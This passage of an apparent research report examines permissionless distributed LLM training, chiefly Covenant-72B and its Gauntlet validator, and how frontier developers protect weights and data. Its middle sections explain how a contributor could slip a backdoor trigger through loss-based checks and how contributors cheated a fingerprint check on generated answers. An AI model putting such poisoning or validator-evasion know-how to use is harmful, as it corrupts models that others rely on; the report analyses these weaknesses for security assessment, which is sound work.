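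| Templar's first full run | 1.2 billion | Anyone | The whole model and assigned text | Gauntlet |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone | The whole model and assigned text, including the annealing mixture | Gauntlet |
| Pluralis's public run | 7.5 billion | Members of the public | One stage of the model | A weak check that machines ran the right code |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Nobody outside the project | One stage per chip | Not applicable |
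| CrowdGPT's Crowd-v1 | 0.66 billion | Community volunteers | The whole model, with random starting weights | Not documented |

### How open the runs were

Some of these runs were less open than their publicity suggests. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, which appears to describe INTELLECT-1, reported that people could contribute only by renting chips that Prime Intellect had selected, at about $20 an hour. This made contributing more like donating money than connecting one's own machine to the run.

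Orion-100B had no outside contributors. Cruz's *Orion-100B* explains that the company Macrocosmos rented 48 chips from several providers in five American data centres, and plans to admit untrusted contributors later. Macrocosmos stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, when the model had processed 1.1 billion tokens. At the average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, matching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion would have taken almost four years. The run therefore tested the communication method but provides no evidence about training with untrusted contributors.

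CrowdGPT is at an even earlier stage. Its *Crowd-v1* is a set of random starting weights for volunteers to train together. The project publishes checksums so volunteers can confirm they downloaded the right file, but it doesn't explain how it will check what they send back.

These records cannot show whether a developer could keep secrets in a shared run, because Covenant-72B, Templar's first model, Consilience and Orion-100B were all trained on public collections of web text. A contributor who kept a copy of everything would not have breached confidentiality, and nobody had a reason to steal the data or to report a theft.

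### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest completed run that anyone could join. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO, and is divided into projects called subnets. Templar was the name of Covenant AI's pre-training project on Subnet 3. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One* dates the run's start to 12 September 2025 and describes participation as free to anyone in the world, with no approval process.

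Admission was open, but the run was still hard to join because each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, whose company has a competing method, puts the price of eight at about $50 an hour. Each of the run's 6,190 rounds took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, or 91 days in total. At that price, a contributor with eight chips would have paid roughly $109,000 to stay throughout.

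But contributors did not have to stay for the whole run. The annealing phase lasted only 90 rounds, or about 32 hours, and taking part in it would have cost each contributor around $1,600. The fourteen contributors who could together have reassembled nearly the whole annealing mixture would have spent about $22,000 in total, before counting any rewards they earned. Covenant AI had published the proportions anyway, but a company with a private mixture would find that price worryingly low.

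On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and the validator used 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. The extra contributors let the validator replace anyone who dropped out. Lidin and colleagues call their count of 70 participants a lower bound, because an address on the blockchain can pass to a new owner. But one owner can also hold several addresses, so the number of independent people could have been smaller than 70.

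Low turnout affected the training. The organisers had planned to reduce the learning rate steadily, but around local step 80,000 they held it constant for 13,500 steps, because with so few contributors the model needed longer to reach its target amount of text. Around step 110,000 the loss stopped improving, and they reduced the size of the shared update by 35 per cent, which helped. A company training on its own chips also faces failures and plateaus, but it knows in advance how many chips it will have.

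The organisers also did not know exactly how much text the model was trained on. Contributors sent only pseudo-gradients and could speed up their own software, so Templar Research estimated the total from the number of contributors, the expected batch size and a correction for failed uploads. Multiplying the reported averages gives 1.23 trillion tokens, while the official figure is about 1.1 trillion. When the organisers noticed that contributors had become faster, they shortened the time allowed for each round. The uncertainty about the total is harmless in a public experiment, but it matters to a developer worried about poisoning, because the organiser could not verify even how much text had produced an update.

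The finished model performed respectably by the standards of a few years earlier. Lidin and colleagues compared it with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. The scores are percentages of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
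| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matched K2 on average and came within two points of Llama 2. It was far better than earlier models trained over the internet. On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 and Consilience scored 24.2, which is about what random guessing would achieve on four-choice questions. The comparison with Llama 2 somewhat overstates the method's merits, because Covenant-72B was trained on newer and more carefully filtered web text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imprecise, but it is still clear that lazy or hostile contributors did not ruin the model.

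Covenant AI then fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and exercises, outside the shared run. The resulting assistant followed instructions better than the assistants based on K2 and Llama 2, scoring 64.7 on the IFEval benchmark against 45.5 and 40.7. It did worse than the K2 assistant on school mathematics problems, scoring 63.9 against 79.0. Clark (2026), in *LLMs training other LLMs*, judged that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

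### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B and Templar's earlier 1.2-billion-weight model both relied on validator software called Gauntlet, which *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes. Gauntlet's scores determine whose updates enter the model and how much each contributor earns. The details below come from the smaller run, where the organisers documented them most fully.

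At the end of every round, contributors place their updates in cloud storage during a short window. Gauntlet first runs quick checks on many contributors and penalises anyone whose update is missing, early, late or in the wrong format. Contributors also send two values from each block of their weights, which the validator compares with its own copy of the model. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, each round moved every weight up or down by the same fixed amount, so dividing the average difference by that amount shows roughly how many rounds a contributor is behind. A contributor who is more than about three rounds behind fails the check.

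The expensive test measures whether an update improves the model. With θ for the current weights, Δₚ for contributor p's update and L for the error on some text D, the score is

$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

A positive score means the error fell. The validator sets β below the normal step size because one contributor's update is noisier than the average of many, and a full step can make a useful update look harmful.

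Gauntlet repeats this test on two samples of text, one from the contributor's assigned data and one chosen at random from the rest. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest update should do better on the assigned sample. The validator keeps a running score for this comparison:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

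The sign is +1 if the assigned sample improved more and −1 if it improved less, and γ sets how slowly the score changes. If an honest contributor passes four comparisons in five, μ settles around 0.6. Someone who copies another contributor's update has no advantage on their own assigned text, so they pass about half the comparisons and their μ settles near zero. Each failure of the quick checks also multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of it.

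Raw improvements vary too much between rounds to compare directly. Lidin and colleagues found that the order of contributors within a round was more reliable, so Gauntlet converts it into a rating with OpenSkill, a system designed to rank players in multiplayer games. In a simulation, a contributor who processed twice as much text rose in the ranking, and one who was three rounds behind fell. The final score is this rating multiplied by μ.

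The validator averages the updates from the highest-scoring contributors with equal weight, using 15 contributors in the smaller run and up to 20 in Covenant-72B. Before averaging, it scales the updates to the same length in the smaller run and relative to the median length in Covenant-72B.

| Check | Misconduct it catches | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and format | Missing, late or malformed updates | Any punctual update in the right format |
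| Comparison of weights | Training from an outdated model | Someone who reports the right values but trains differently |
| Error before and after | Random noise and updates that clearly harm the model | Harmful changes that also reduce the error |
| Assigned against random text | Copying, and sending one update from several addresses | Training on the assigned text and on poison as well |
| Ranking over time | Lucky results and persistently poor work | Someone who earns a good rating before attacking |
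| Scaling | Oversized updates | Changes concentrated in a few weights |

Gauntlet would probably not detect a backdoor. A contributor could train on the assigned text and mix in a small amount of poisoned data that teaches the model a response to a secret trigger. The update would still reduce the loss on ordinary text, and most of all on the assigned text, so it would pass every test. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, a working backdoor left the validation loss almost unchanged, and Gauntlet's main test also measures loss. The average contributor to Covenant-72B supplied about 6 per cent of each combined update, which would dilute the poison, but the same contributor could add it again for thousands of rounds.

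The validator also tests fewer updates than it uses. In the smaller run, it evaluated the loss for five contributors' updates each round but combined updates from 15, so at least ten entered the model each round without a fresh test. Lidin and colleagues concede that malicious contributors may escape detection and that a single bad update can enter the model before the validator reacts. Neither of their papers reports a test with a planted backdoor.

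Nobody has reported a backdoor in Covenant-72B, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Backdoors are difficult to find without knowing the trigger, and the model isn't important enough for many people to have looked. For the same reason, few attackers would have bothered to plant one. A backdoor in a model that millions of people use would be worth far more to an attacker, so a frontier developer can't assume that its contributors would behave as well as those who helped train an experimental model.

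*Permissionless Scaling* raises a less sinister worry, that contributors may work to raise their Gauntlet scores instead of improving the model. The 1.2-billion-weight run provides some evidence of this. During its first half, the model learned faster than a comparison model trained conventionally, and Lidin and colleagues suspect that contributors either processed extra text or tuned their settings to reduce the loss immediately. By the end the two models were about equal, with 51.0 per cent each on HellaSwag and 71.4 against 71.9 per cent on PIQA, so any such tuning evidently did no serious harm.

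### Reported misconduct

Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the project, describes two common kinds of fraud on Templar's subnet. Some contributors copied updates from other people's storage, which had to be readable for the system to work. Others did good work until they had a high rating, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards while the rating lasted. The comparison of assigned and random text is meant to catch the first group, and the checks for missing updates are meant to catch the second.

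The guide also reports the most serious known attack on the subnet. On Christmas Day, someone sent updates with extremely large values and disrupted the entire run, and the developers stayed up for 48 hours fixing it. Learn Bittensor gives no year, but its account predates the start of Covenant-72B in September 2025, so the attack happened in 2024 at the latest. Lidin and colleagues don't describe the incident, but they give an oversized update as an example of what a single contributor could do. They say that scaling each update significantly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious contributors in practice.

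The attack exploited the weakness of plain averages that Blanchard and colleagues had described in 2017. Learn Bittensor estimates that AI training tolerates only about 5 to 7.5 per cent of bad participants, compared with 49 per cent for Bitcoin, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. One contributor in 15 is 6.7 per cent, so the limit in this run would be a single bad contributor per round.

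According to the guide, contributors who ran the standard software were not competitive enough to keep their places, so everyone who stayed had to modify it. The organisers wanted this competition because it made the run faster, but it left them with no common program whose integrity they could check, and a contributor with unusual software would not have stood out.

Templar's developers published their own account of cheating in a reinforcement learning project, Templar Research's *grail-v0*. Outside contributors generated answers to mathematics problems, and the company used them to train a model with 1.5 billion weights. Validators confirmed that the right model had processed each answer by checking a fingerprint of its activations, much as INTELLECT-2's did with TOPLOC. Contributors found two ways around this:

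- They wrote answers with a smaller, cheaper model and used the correct one only to obtain valid fingerprints, the gap that Ong and colleagues had acknowledged in TOPLOC.
- They altered the first few tokens of an answer to slip in a shortcut or the solution itself. The model then had nothing left to work out, and its answers became very short.

The developers responded by checking the probability that the correct model would have assigned to each token. The most useful measure was the tenth percentile of an answer's token probabilities. They examined the beginning of each answer separately because contributors had made their changes there. Natural variation can cause an answer to fail this check, so they banned a contributor only if a large share of the sampled answers failed. A failed fingerprint led to an immediate ban. Both kinds of ban lasted about two hours.

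Two hours is enough to make cheating unprofitable but would barely inconvenience a saboteur. The company also began training on answers before the validators had finished checking them, so bad answers could influence the model for one window of about six minutes. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilise learning, but a backdoor can work without destabilising anything. The busiest contributor submitted more than 7,000 answers per window, though the company trained on only a quarter to a third of what it received, which would have removed some of the poison by chance. The developers say they have not yet formally ruled out certain other attacks.

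Both of Templar's projects discouraged contributors from splitting their machines among many addresses by making rewards grow faster than output. Under Gauntlet, rewards depend on the square of the score, so if score is proportional to computing power, someone who divides ten chips among ten addresses earns a tenth of what they would with one. The reinforcement learning project used the fourth power, so the same split cuts the reward to a thousandth. This works well against people who want money, but a saboteur willing to lose the reward can still use as many addresses as they can afford. The payment rule also favours a few large contributors, each of whom has more influence.

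In June 2025, Macrocosmos opened a pipeline-parallel run on Bittensor to everyone, aiming to train a model of 15 billion weights split into five stages. Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and adversarial attacks. The company switched to a model a tenth of that size and ran more than 700 controlled experiments before trying larger ones. Cruz doesn't describe the attacks or separate their effects from the overload, so the episode can't show how vulnerable pipelines are. But the company rented every machine itself when it later scaled up to 100 billion weights, which suggests it was wary of relying on outside contributors.

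Failures were common even without attackers. TAO Times' *Alpha Tokens Pump* reports that Templar's team had completed more than 200 runs by the time training was stable at 1.2 billion weights. During Covenant-72B, the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave contributors with mismatched copies of the model. When copies don't match, an organiser can easily mistake an honest contributor for a bad one.

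All these reports come from projects on Bittensor. No attacks are publicly known on INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2, Consilience or Pluralis's public run. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience approved their contributors, which may explain the lack of known attacks on them, but two runs are too few to establish that approval worked.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

The most damaging conflict around Covenant-72B arose after training had ended, between the organisers and the network. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it in practice while claiming that nobody did. Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets, stopped the team moderating its own channels, deprecated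 its infrastructure and sold tokens to pressure the company. TAO's price fell 15 per cent within two hours.

Steeves denied the accusations the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves says that nobody in Steeves's position can suspend payments, that the sales were under 1 per cent of the money invested in Dare's teams, and that the subnets were not running. Steeves admitted to temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. In these replies, Steeves did not address Dare's broader claim about who controls upgrades to the network.

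The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. Token sales automatically reduce a subnet's payments, so Steeves could have lowered them by selling tokens, without any special power to suspend them. The claim that the subnets were idle also has some support. TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?* confirms that after the 72-billion-weight run, Templar's subnet was destroying nearly all the tokens meant for contributors. This Week in Startups' *Bittensor's (alleged) $10M rug pull* (2026) discussed an allegation that the departing team had also sold $10 million in tokens. MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026) reports that Steeves apologised on 11 April for token holders' losses.

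None of the charges concerned stolen data or a poisoned model, but they show how much central control can remain in a run that anyone may join. Gauntlet allows for several validators, but in the smaller run the validator with the most staked tokens supplied both the official checkpoints and the list of accepted contributors. The run's own organisers also came to distrust the governance of the network it ran on. A company that used such a network would have to trust its operators as well as the contributors.

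OpenAgents' *OAPN #3* reports that contributors revived the abandoned subnets from the published code and that some people connected with Templar moved to another project. Subnet 3 became Teutonic, which replaced shared updates with a competition. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* explains that anyone could download the current best model, train it however they liked and submit the result as a challenge. If the new weights had a reliably lower error on a common sample of text, they replaced the old ones. Teutonic accepted 203 of the 2,163 challenges it judged between 2 June and 10 August 2026.

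This arrangement gives an attacker much more power than Gauntlet does. The winner supplies every weight in the model and only has to pass a test of ordinary error, which is close to the position of the dishonest company in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems. Contributors didn't have to disclose their training data, so nobody could repeat the work to check it. Later winners started from earlier winners' models and might have weakened a backdoor without knowing it was there, or passed it on.

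The published model has 8.6 billion weights, about an eighth as many as Covenant-72B, yet it reportedly beats that model on ten of eleven benchmarks, including MMLU by 75.3 to 67.1. Dendrite Holdings acknowledges that nobody has independently reproduced the scores and that its documentation doesn't show whether anyone checked the training data for benchmark questions. Contributors could have trained on those questions, deliberately or by accident, so the scores are not good evidence that the competition works better than shared training.

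### The distance from the frontier

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing of frontier runs. Covenant-72B's final figures don't change that picture. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per weight per token, which gives

$$6 \times 72.7 \times 10^{9} \times 1.1 \times 10^{12} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

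operations, so a run a thousand times larger would need about 5 × 10²⁶. The number of chips leads to a similar conclusion. An average of 16.9 contributors with eight chips each is 135 chips, and a cluster of 100,000 has about 740 times as many.

Newer open projects have not narrowed the gap with frontier developers. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but it trained so briefly that it used about 1/700 of the computing. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes Steeves promising a model with a trillion weights, over a hundred times as many as in the model Teutonic published in August. Frontier developers have continued to expand, so the gap has probably grown since Epoch AI's estimate.

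Prime Intellect also returned to a conventional cluster. After opening the training of INTELLECT-2 to outsiders earlier in 2025, it trained INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion weights, on 512 Nvidia H200 chips that same year. The company does not appear to have explained the change. Secrecy is an unlikely reason, because it published the weights and the training software. Speed and convenience are more plausible reasons, and they would matter even more to a larger company.

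The gap also limits the use of these records for predicting security. A run a thousand times larger would combine updates from about 17,000 contributors of the same size. Each would have 0.006 per cent of the influence, which would make sabotage by one person much harder. But a validator that tested five contributors per round, as in Templar's first run, would test each one fewer than twice on average in 6,190 rounds. The organiser would need about 1,100 times as much checking per round to keep the smaller run's ratio of checks to contributors, and every contributor would still receive the whole model.

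## Incidents, security policies and law: how frontier developers guard data and weights

No frontier developer has publicly tried open training, so the best evidence of what they fear is how they behave when outsiders already hold some of their secrets. Developers buy training data from contractors and sell access to their models to millions of strangers, and both arrangements have gone wrong.

### Data contractors

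After pre-training, developers train a model on questions, example answers and scoring rules that people write for the purpose. Contractors hire these people and pass on the developer's instructions, so they learn what the developer wants its next model to do better. *Permissionless Scaling* expected companies to keep this kind of training signal from strangers.

Scale AI, one of the largest contractors, was careless with these instructions. In 2025, Business Insider found that it ran clients' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Business Insider's reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Anyone with the link could also edit some documents, so a saboteur could have rewritten the instructions for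 the people producing training data. Nobody has reported such tampering, and no client is known to have left because of the exposed files.

Clients were already leaving Scale AI over its ties to Meta, which bought 49 per cent of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025 and hired its founder. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end the relationship, and that Meta's competitors feared revealing their research priorities to it. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, though it said it had started before the deal and needed more specialised data.

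This is fairly good evidence for the confidentiality argument. Scale was a known company under contract, yet a major client left because a rival, Meta, owned part of it, before anyone had shown that Meta received anything. In a permissionless run, a rival could join without anyone knowing, so a company that left Scale over this would have a stronger reason to avoid such a run.

The breach at Mercor, a younger competitor of Scale's, is harder to interpret. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April 2026 it confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive company and user data (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The attackers used a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a popular open-source software library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes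 AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the loss may have included the methods behind leading language models, and that a class action lawsuit affects more than 40,000 people.

Meta suspended all its work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated the breach, two sources told WIRED (*Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach*, 2026), and other large AI companies were reconsidering theirs. OpenAI kept its projects running but checked whether the attackers had reached its proprietary datasets, according to Benzinga. Meta did not immediately answer Benzinga's questions, so its motive for the suspension is inferred from the timing and the sources' accounts.

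Mercor survived the breach. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July the company was in talks for a valuation of $20 billion, twice its earlier one. Investors evidently expected developers to keep buying from it.

The Mercor case is a weaker argument for refusing unverified contributors than it might seem. None of these reports attributes the attack to the experts Mercor had hired, and a run limited to approved contributors could suffer the same kind of attack. The case also shows that developers tolerate considerable exposure, since buying data from Mercor reveals parts of their recipe to many people they have never met. But each expert needs only part of the recipe, Mercor knows who the experts are, and the developer can hold Mercor to a contract. A permissionless run would lose the last two protections and, judging by the earlier arithmetic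 about random shards, most of the first.

### Copying a model through its answers

An outsider can learn from a model without seeing its weights or training data. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distills them without permission.

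In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The White House made similar accusations in an April memo, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

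The NSA, CISA and FBI gave the US government's most detailed account in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named six companies and listed models that the companies had allegedly copied. The table shows the agencies' claims beside the number of exchanges Anthropic had counted by February.

| Company | Period, according to the agencies | What it allegedly sought | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
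|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Reasoning, legal and other specialised skills | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning text, software engineering | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service, image creation | Not in the February account |
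| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agents | Not in the February account |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus output | Not in the February account |

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless in fact and law, described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

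The ministry is right that American companies train on Chinese models' output, but the double standard is smaller than it suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

An earlier argument from China's Ministry of Commerce is also unconvincing. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. By Anthropic's account, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

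The American account also contains errors. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They may have meant later DeepSeek models, but the dates can't all be right. The list of models Moonshot is said to have copied also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence. Anthropic bases its "high confidence" attribution of the campaigns on internet addresses and request metadata that outsiders can't inspect. It seems very likely that large-scale distillation took place, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it. The agencies' description of distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy goes further than the published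 numbers support.

Those numbers suggest the copying was useful. If an exchange produced 1,000 tokens on average (Anthropic gives no figure), 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, slightly more than Covenant-72B's whole annealing mixture. Those tokens would cost $800,000 at the $50 per million output tokens that Fortune quotes for Anthropic's Fable model. That is a small expense for a company training a large model, and older models or shared subscriptions would have cost less.

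Some of the requests were meant to collect training signals directly. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model, a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning, by having it grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given. Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

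Developers try to protect this reasoning text because it is useful for training other models to reason. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the full text and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Frontier developers have rarely given competition openly as a reason for withholding a training signal. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect attempts to extract reasoning, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. The agencies recommend that developers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected copiers. The Next Web points out that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers.

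A contributor who generates rollouts would not need any of these tricks, because the model runs on the contributor's machine, which holds the weights and produces the full reasoning text. In INTELLECT-2, the contributor also ran the scoring program. Hiding reasoning from paying customers would make little sense if the company then sent anonymous contributors the means to produce as much of it as they like. Of all the developers' practices, hiding reasoning most clearly supports the claim about training signals.

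The distillation disputes also show how little an account reveals about the person behind it. One reseller that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one as soon as Anthropic banned it. This was a Sybil attack on a company that charges for access and has staff looking for fraud. A shared training run that identifies contributors only by free cryptographic addresses would probably be more vulnerable to such attacks. Whitelisting would help only if the organisers checked more than an email address and a payment card.

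Leaking a data mixture does the developer less harm if a rival can already pay to use the model's public interface and distil a useful copy of its behaviour. But a distilled model is not the same as the original, and Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that the abilities of distilled models would last. Someone with the weights has the original model and can keep using it after the developer closes every account.

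### Security rules for weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the think tank RAND, proposes five security levels for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A skilled professional taking an opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
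| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's cyber agency on an ordinary operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agency on a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

A permissionless run with data parallelism doesn't reach even the first level, because an attacker can get the weights by joining. At the price Cruz gives for eight B200 chips, one round of training Covenant-72B cost a contributor about $18. RAND's researchers advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access, whereas at least 70 participants received Covenant-72B's weights.

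When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, its measures included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are so large, a low enough limit would slow a thief's copying so much that the company would have time to notice. INTELLECT-2 sent its full weights to every rollout contributor each round, which is the kind of outflow such a limit is meant to prevent.

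OpenAI described comparable controls in 2024. More than one person had to approve access to the storage that held its research models, and network rules restricted where data could go. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the framework's "Critical" level of dangerous capability, even if OpenAI never releases the model. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection at roughly level 2 on RAND's scale for models that could give serious help with certain weapons or cyberattacks, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.

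Companies revise these policies often, and the rules above are about theft, so a ban on shared training can only be inferred from them. That inference is very safe for data parallelism and outsourced rollouts, because a developer can't require two people to authorise each access to the weights while sending copies to anyone who asks. The rules conflict less clearly with pipeline parallelism, although an attacker with enough addresses could still collect every stage.

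The policies still let developers use other companies' computers. Anthropic offers Claude through outside cloud platforms and has agreed to use computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok, a direct competitor to Claude. Running Claude on SpaceX's machines presumably means putting the weights there, under whatever protections the two companies agreed. Anthropic's apparent willingness to put its weights on a rival's hardware suggests that developers care less about who owns the hardware than about whether they can identify the owner and hold it to a contract.

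### Trade secrets

US law gives developers another reason to insist on identified partners. Federal law protects information as a trade secret only if the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and the information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. Weights, data mixtures and reward designs could all qualify.

A developer can share a trade secret with employees and contractors who have agreed to keep it confidential without losing it. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people with no duty to protect it. On that principle, a developer who sent its weights to strangers without any conditions would lose trade secret protection for them.

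The outcome is less clear if every contributor must accept confidentiality terms before joining. Courts accept measures that are reasonable in the circumstances, and a developer could argue that a binding agreement is enough. A court might answer that an agreement with an anonymous address gives almost no protection, because nobody can enforce it. No court is known to have decided this for a shared training run. The second argument seems stronger, at least for something as valuable as a frontier model.

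These cases are hard to win even when the suspects are known. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling. Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that the documents included strategies about a large customer. Scale could sue because it knew who Ling was and where he had gone. xAI also knew the names of the former employees in its suit against OpenAI, but a federal judge dismissed that case in June 2026. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

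A developer whose secrets leaked from a permissionless run would face the same difficulty, without even a named suspect. If a rival later trained a suspiciously similar model, the developer would have to show that the rival got the secret improperly. The law allows competitors to work out a secret independently or by reverse engineering, so the rival could reply that it had found a good data mixture through its own experiments. Trade-secret law therefore gives developers a strong reason to use verified contributors. The weak remedy also explains why developers prefer to prevent leaks rather than rely on suing afterwards.

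### Data licences and copyright

Developers also hold texts that belong to other people, and permission to train on a text may not include permission to distribute copies. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies speech and text collections to researchers, prohibits ordinary licensees from redistributing its data outside their research group. Frontier developers' contracts with publishers are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell how many contain a similar rule. But publishers who charge for their archives are unlikely to let a customer send copies to anonymous third parties.

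Copyright law also treats making a copy and distributing copies as separate acts. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The judge also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, partly because the company had not redistributed the copies. The judge did not extend fair use to the pirated books in Anthropic's library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

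Another ruling that month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, is closer to the situation of a shared run. The judge found that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence presented, but did not decide a claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through BitTorrent. BitTorrent users normally upload pieces of a file to strangers while they download the rest. An organiser who gave contributors shards of copyrighted text would also be distributing pieces, and might struggle to defend this as necessary for training.

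Copyright holders have also acted against those who pass on training data. In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got a hosting site to remove Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. Most lawsuits against developers are still about training itself. Textbook authors sued Meta in July 2026 for allegedly training its Llama model on their books without permission or payment, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*. Their claim does not depend on whether Meta trained alone or with unverified contributors.

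Personal data could cause similar trouble. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI had let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent. The alleged reviewers worked for known companies, so sending users' conversations to unidentified contributors would be harder to defend.

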